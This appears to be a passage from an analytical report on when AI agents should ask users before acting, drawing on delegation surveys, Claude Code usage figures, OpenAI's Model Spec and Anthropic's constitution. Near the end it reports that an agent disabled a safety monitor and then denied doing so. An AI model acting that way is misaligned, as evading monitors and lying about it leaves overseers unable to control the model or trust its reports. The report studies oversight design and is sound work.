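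High scorers also liked the forcing designs less than an immediate suggestion, while low scorers showed no significant preference. If a company let users choose, those who would gain most might therefore turn the designs off. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most demanding designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

The rule for when to ask can help identify those cases. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time, and asking for the traveller's view first raises her catch rate from 10% with a simple prompt to 30%, but takes an extra $5 worth of her time. If a wrong booking would cost her $2,000, asking first saves $20 on average, which is worth the time. If it would cost $200, asking first saves only $2, which isn't. The benefit also shrinks if people who dislike being asked first switch to an assistant that never asks, because their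 catch rate falls to zero. Once more than two thirds of users have switched, the average catch rate is lower than if everyone had kept the simple prompt.

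## What people want to delegate and what developers tell assistants to do

Well-designed questions don't protect users who switch to an assistant that never asks any, so designers have reason to find out how much people want to delegate. They can ask people, observe what people do, or find out later what people regret, but these methods may give conflicting answers.

### What people say they want

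Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. The ratings showed how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4). The table shows the areas with the highest and lowest average ratings, and one in between.

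| Area | Average | Wanted none | Wanted the entire amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Even for travel, people chose not to hand over the whole task in about four in five answers. In personal finance, nearly as many people wanted the AI to do everything as wanted it to do nothing, so a default based on the average would suit neither group.

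People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less automation. The statistical model predicts a difference of about 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 4 between someone who was not at all worried and someone who was extremely worried. It predicts a difference of about 1.9 points across the same range of trust in the agent. A survey taken at one time can't show that worry or trust caused the preference.

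How much work people want an AI to do is also separate from whether they want it to ask first. Wheeler and colleagues came closer to measuring the second by asking people to describe how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result, 66% asked for help or suggestions, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an agent that arranged appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription first and show proof afterwards.

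Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Their count supports this only weakly, because 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or override. The true share is probably higher, since the survey didn't ask directly about approval, and people who ask for "help" with a decision may assume they will make it themselves. But the survey doesn't show that most people want to approve each step. The respondents were also imagining an agent, and 62% already had a positive attitude to AI.

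Wheeler and colleagues also describe Shao and colleagues' audit of paid work, which covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. The workers may have known about difficulties the experts had missed, wanted to protect their jobs, or valued doing the work. Only the first reason would mean the experts were mistaken, because they were judging only what was technically necessary.

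### What people do

Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from programmers. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more. Blockchain News, reporting on Anthropic's study, says new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. A turn is one message from the user and the work that follows. Anthropic found in its later study that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were independent, about 19% of new users' sessions and 31% of experienced users' sessions would contain at least one.

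These two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every command can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has turned approval off has to interrupt it. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the work. The figures don't show how well they supervise, because nobody knows how many of the other 91% of turns needed an interruption. Also, the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

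Anthropic points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from users changing that setting to suit themselves.

Users mostly decided what to do and left Claude to decide how. According to Anthropic, Claude still took about eight actions per message when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts seem to delegate more of the work, perhaps because they can say precisely what they want.

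This is close to what many survey respondents described, with the person setting the goal and the AI doing most of the work. Stated wishes and behaviour therefore conflict less than the approval settings suggest, although the programmers and the survey respondents were different people with different tasks. A model produced the decision counts by reading the transcripts and crediting each decision to Claude or the user. If a user agreed to an approach Claude had suggested, the counts can't show whether the user would have chosen it without Claude, and the analysts who worked with a persuasive agent rarely resisted it.

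### Ratings and regret

People can also be pleased with help that they later wish they had refused. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, which examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might leave people with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The study estimated that about one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to seriously distort people's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had the potential to seriously distort their actions.

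Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than other conversations. The pattern reversed when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted judgement or against their own values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then told Claude they regretted it. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

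The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and a model classified which conversations were harmful. Most of these conversations were requests for advice, not tasks for an agent. Still, the ratings give developers reason not to treat immediate approval as proof that an assistant has served someone well. A developer that trained its models on such ratings could reward exchanges that people later regret.

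*AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the long-term preferences people express from immediate desires that they often regret, and argues that AI should serve the long-term preferences. In a nationally representative sample of American generative AI users, people who felt more able to shape a model's output reported more control and greater gains in what they could do. Both measures are self-reported, so people who were getting good results may simply have felt more in control.

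### Which evidence should set the default?

Suppose a traveller says she wants to approve every booking, then approves forty in a row, each within a second of seeing it. A month later, she regrets the booking that cost her a refund. A designer could cite her stated wish as a reason to ask, her behaviour as a reason not to, and her regret as a reason to ask about refunds.

Her stated wish should carry the most weight in settling which decisions are hers, because it is the only one of the three pieces of evidence that directly concerns what she wants to decide. She doesn't withdraw that wish by approving quickly. She may do so because the assistant asks about trivial bookings, or because its message leaves out the refund. Her behaviour is better evidence about how the assistant should ask. Forty instant approvals suggest that the prompts aren't working, which is a reason to combine them, reword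 them or replace some with a spending limit.

Regret can reveal what wishes and behaviour would not, because people learn from the result what they had overlooked. But regret is biased by outcomes. The traveller may regret buying a sensible ticket if the client then cancels the meeting, even though it was a good decision at the time. People also regret only the losses they notice, so an analyst who never learns that a coin flip determined her choice of method won't regret that choice.

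A better question for a follow-up survey would be whether she wishes the assistant had asked her first, given what it knew at the time. Developers should also survey people whose assistants did ask, since someone who lost a seat while the assistant waited for an answer may wish it hadn't. If many people wish the assistant had asked before giving up a refund, developers should make it do so by default, even if most users quickly approve such requests.

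The case for relying on regret is strongest when a step is irreversible. If the assistant can undo a booking, it can follow the user's behaviour and adjust if she objects. If it has already sent a message to a client or forfeited a refund, her first objection comes too late to help her, though it can still help the next user. An explicit instruction, such as telling the assistant to handle cancellations alone, still takes priority.

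### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's introduction to the version of 29 October 2026, explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version organises the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

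The fullest account of the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. No instruction in a conversation can override a rule at the top level, called "root". Only OpenAI sets the rules at the next level. Developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, can change rules at the third level. Users can lift a "user-level" rule by explicitly saying so. The weakest rules, called guidelines, stop applying when the context makes it clear that they should.

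The most important rule for recommending first covers side effects, such as spending money, sending emails or deleting files. The model needs explicit, specific permission before causing a side effect that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms accept. It should also explain trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where necessary.

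An assistant following this rule therefore considers what the request implies as well as whether the step is irreversible. "Book the 8 a.m. flight" implies paying for it, so the assistant could buy a non-refundable ticket without asking again. "Sort out my flight" is harder to interpret, because it probably implies paying a modest fare, but the traveller may not have meant to give up a refund. The assistant has to judge how much she authorised and whether $240 is modest for her.

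This was a root-level rule until October, but it is now a user-level one, so users can waive it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, although he consulted Claude Opus and reports its response that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Developers may matter more than users here. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that developers and users can both change most of the rules. A travel company could therefore build an assistant that asks less often than OpenAI's default, and its customers might not know that the default is different.

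OpenAI lets users choose not to be asked before an agent acts, but neither users nor developers can tell the model to resist a legitimate order to stop. A new root-level rule requires the model to cooperate when an authorized person tells it to pause or stop, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

The document's examples show what OpenAI has in mind. The first two in this table come from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which later versions have replaced. The bill example comes from KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version, and the dessert example comes from 日本時事新聞.

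| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A user asks for a London business trip and says to book everything | Sets out the plan, with a $4,000 budget, and asks before booking |
| A user wants old promotional emails deleted and unread newsletters stopped | Offers to show the newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive emails instead of deleting them |
| An agent pays a user's bills automatically, and a payee's bank details change | Asks before making that payment |
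| A user who once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets asks for a chocolate dessert | Asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait |

In the London example, the assistant's question is useful because it fills in details the user left out, such as the budget and a preference for nonstop flights. This is true even though the user had already told the assistant to go ahead, and asking again might seem to disregard that decision to delegate. The user approves one plan instead of answering many permission prompts. The 2025 version explains that questions should be few because repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of confirming everything.

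The bill example shows how a standing permission can lapse when the facts behind it change. It is also an easy case, since hardly anyone would want an agent to pay a stranger's account. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A bill from the usual company for twice the usual amount would be a harder test.

KIberblick reports that for unclear, sensitive or costly actions, the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. Disclosure can come before or after the action. If an assistant books a flight and then reports, "I assumed you still wanted to attend in person," it has disclosed its assumption, but the traveller had no chance to object before the purchase. A rule that allows disclosure at either point leaves the model to choose between recommending and acting.

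OpenAI also addresses predicted regret in the new version, using the example of someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the person reflect, but it must not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made", according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The model can therefore question the user because it predicts regret, but it can't refuse to send the email for that reason. The same reasoning explains why, in the dessert example, the model breaks the rules if it orders without comment or flatly refuses.

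OpenAI says the model should speak up when a request conflicts with something the user has said they want to learn. The model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing the task over and working on it together, without turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The rule depends on what users have said about their goals, so it would do little for the traveller's nephew, who has never thought of booking flights as something to learn.

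### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published its equivalent document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about matters within their own purview, even when Claude disagrees.

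Its test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it. If the person has said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. This is much like OpenAI's rule on skill, and it has the same difficulty with people who have never considered the question.

According to the constitution, waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask a question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and reversible. It calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, since that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. This guidance resembles the rule for when to ask, but it includes no numbers.

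The constitution doesn't list the everyday actions that need approval or set a spending limit, so a traveller can't tell from it whether Claude would ask before spending $240. She couldn't be sure from the Model Spec either, because much depends on what her request implied. Relying on judgement lets a model handle cases nobody foresaw, but makes its behaviour harder to predict and harder for outsiders to check. Someone who wants certainty needs a limit that the program enforces.

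### Where products and rules pull apart

Both documents guide the model, while permission settings belong to the program around it. A company can therefore follow its rules in training and still ship a default that prompts users far more or far less often than the rules suggest. When Claude Code asked about every command, it interrupted people over harmless steps that the constitution gives no reason to pause for. An automated check has now replaced those prompts by default, and it can let through an action that is safe but unwelcome. Claude would then ask the user only if its own judgement led it to, so the constitution's guidance matters more than it did under the old default.

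OpenAI's 2025 version requires the user and the assistant to share a clear understanding of what the assistant may do, and says the product's design can establish this. In its example, a coding app has the option "auto-apply code" selected, so the assistant changes the user's code without asking. The example doesn't specify who selected the option. If the company had turned it on by default, the screen would look the same to the model, but the user might never have agreed to it.

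A product can also lack the means to follow the rule. *How Agents Ask for Permission* examined ChatGPT's agent mode in mid-2026 and found that users had no way to approve or refuse its actions in its remote browser. OpenAI's rule on side effects was still at root level then.

Models don't always follow the rules either. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin notes that OpenAI had disclosed a case the week before in which an agent disabled a safety monitor and then denied it. The documents are evidence of what the companies are aiming for, but users need tests of the finished products to know whether an agent will ask before acting.

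### Fewer interruptions, less blame

AI companies have a commercial interest in interrupting people less, because an agent that keeps working gets more done. Customers may well want this too, so their interests often match the company's. These interests are more likely to diverge when a person values making a decision herself, because a company can count completed work more easily than decisions people would have liked to make.

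In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the typical respondent would pay about $9 a month for an AI that automated a workplace task, but only $3 for one that automated a travel task. Yet people wanted to delegate less at work than in travel, with averages of 1.96 and 2.40. If these answers reflect what people would really pay, developers have more to earn from automating work, where people are more reluctant to delegate. Employers also buy much of the software that people use at work, and they may care more about output than about how much their staff get to decide.

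But companies also want to avoid blame, and a record of the user's approval helps them avoid it. They therefore have a reason to keep approval prompts for the steps most likely to end in a dispute, such as payments and messages to other people, while removing them from routine work.

The resulting default may look much like a sensible one, because the steps that lead to disputes are often those where a mistake does most harm. But a company can avoid blame with just a record that the user agreed, whereas preventing harm takes a prompt that people understand and that leads them to refuse bad proposals. A company could show which kind of prompt it had built by planting errors in requests to pay or send messages, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands, and publishing how many its users caught.
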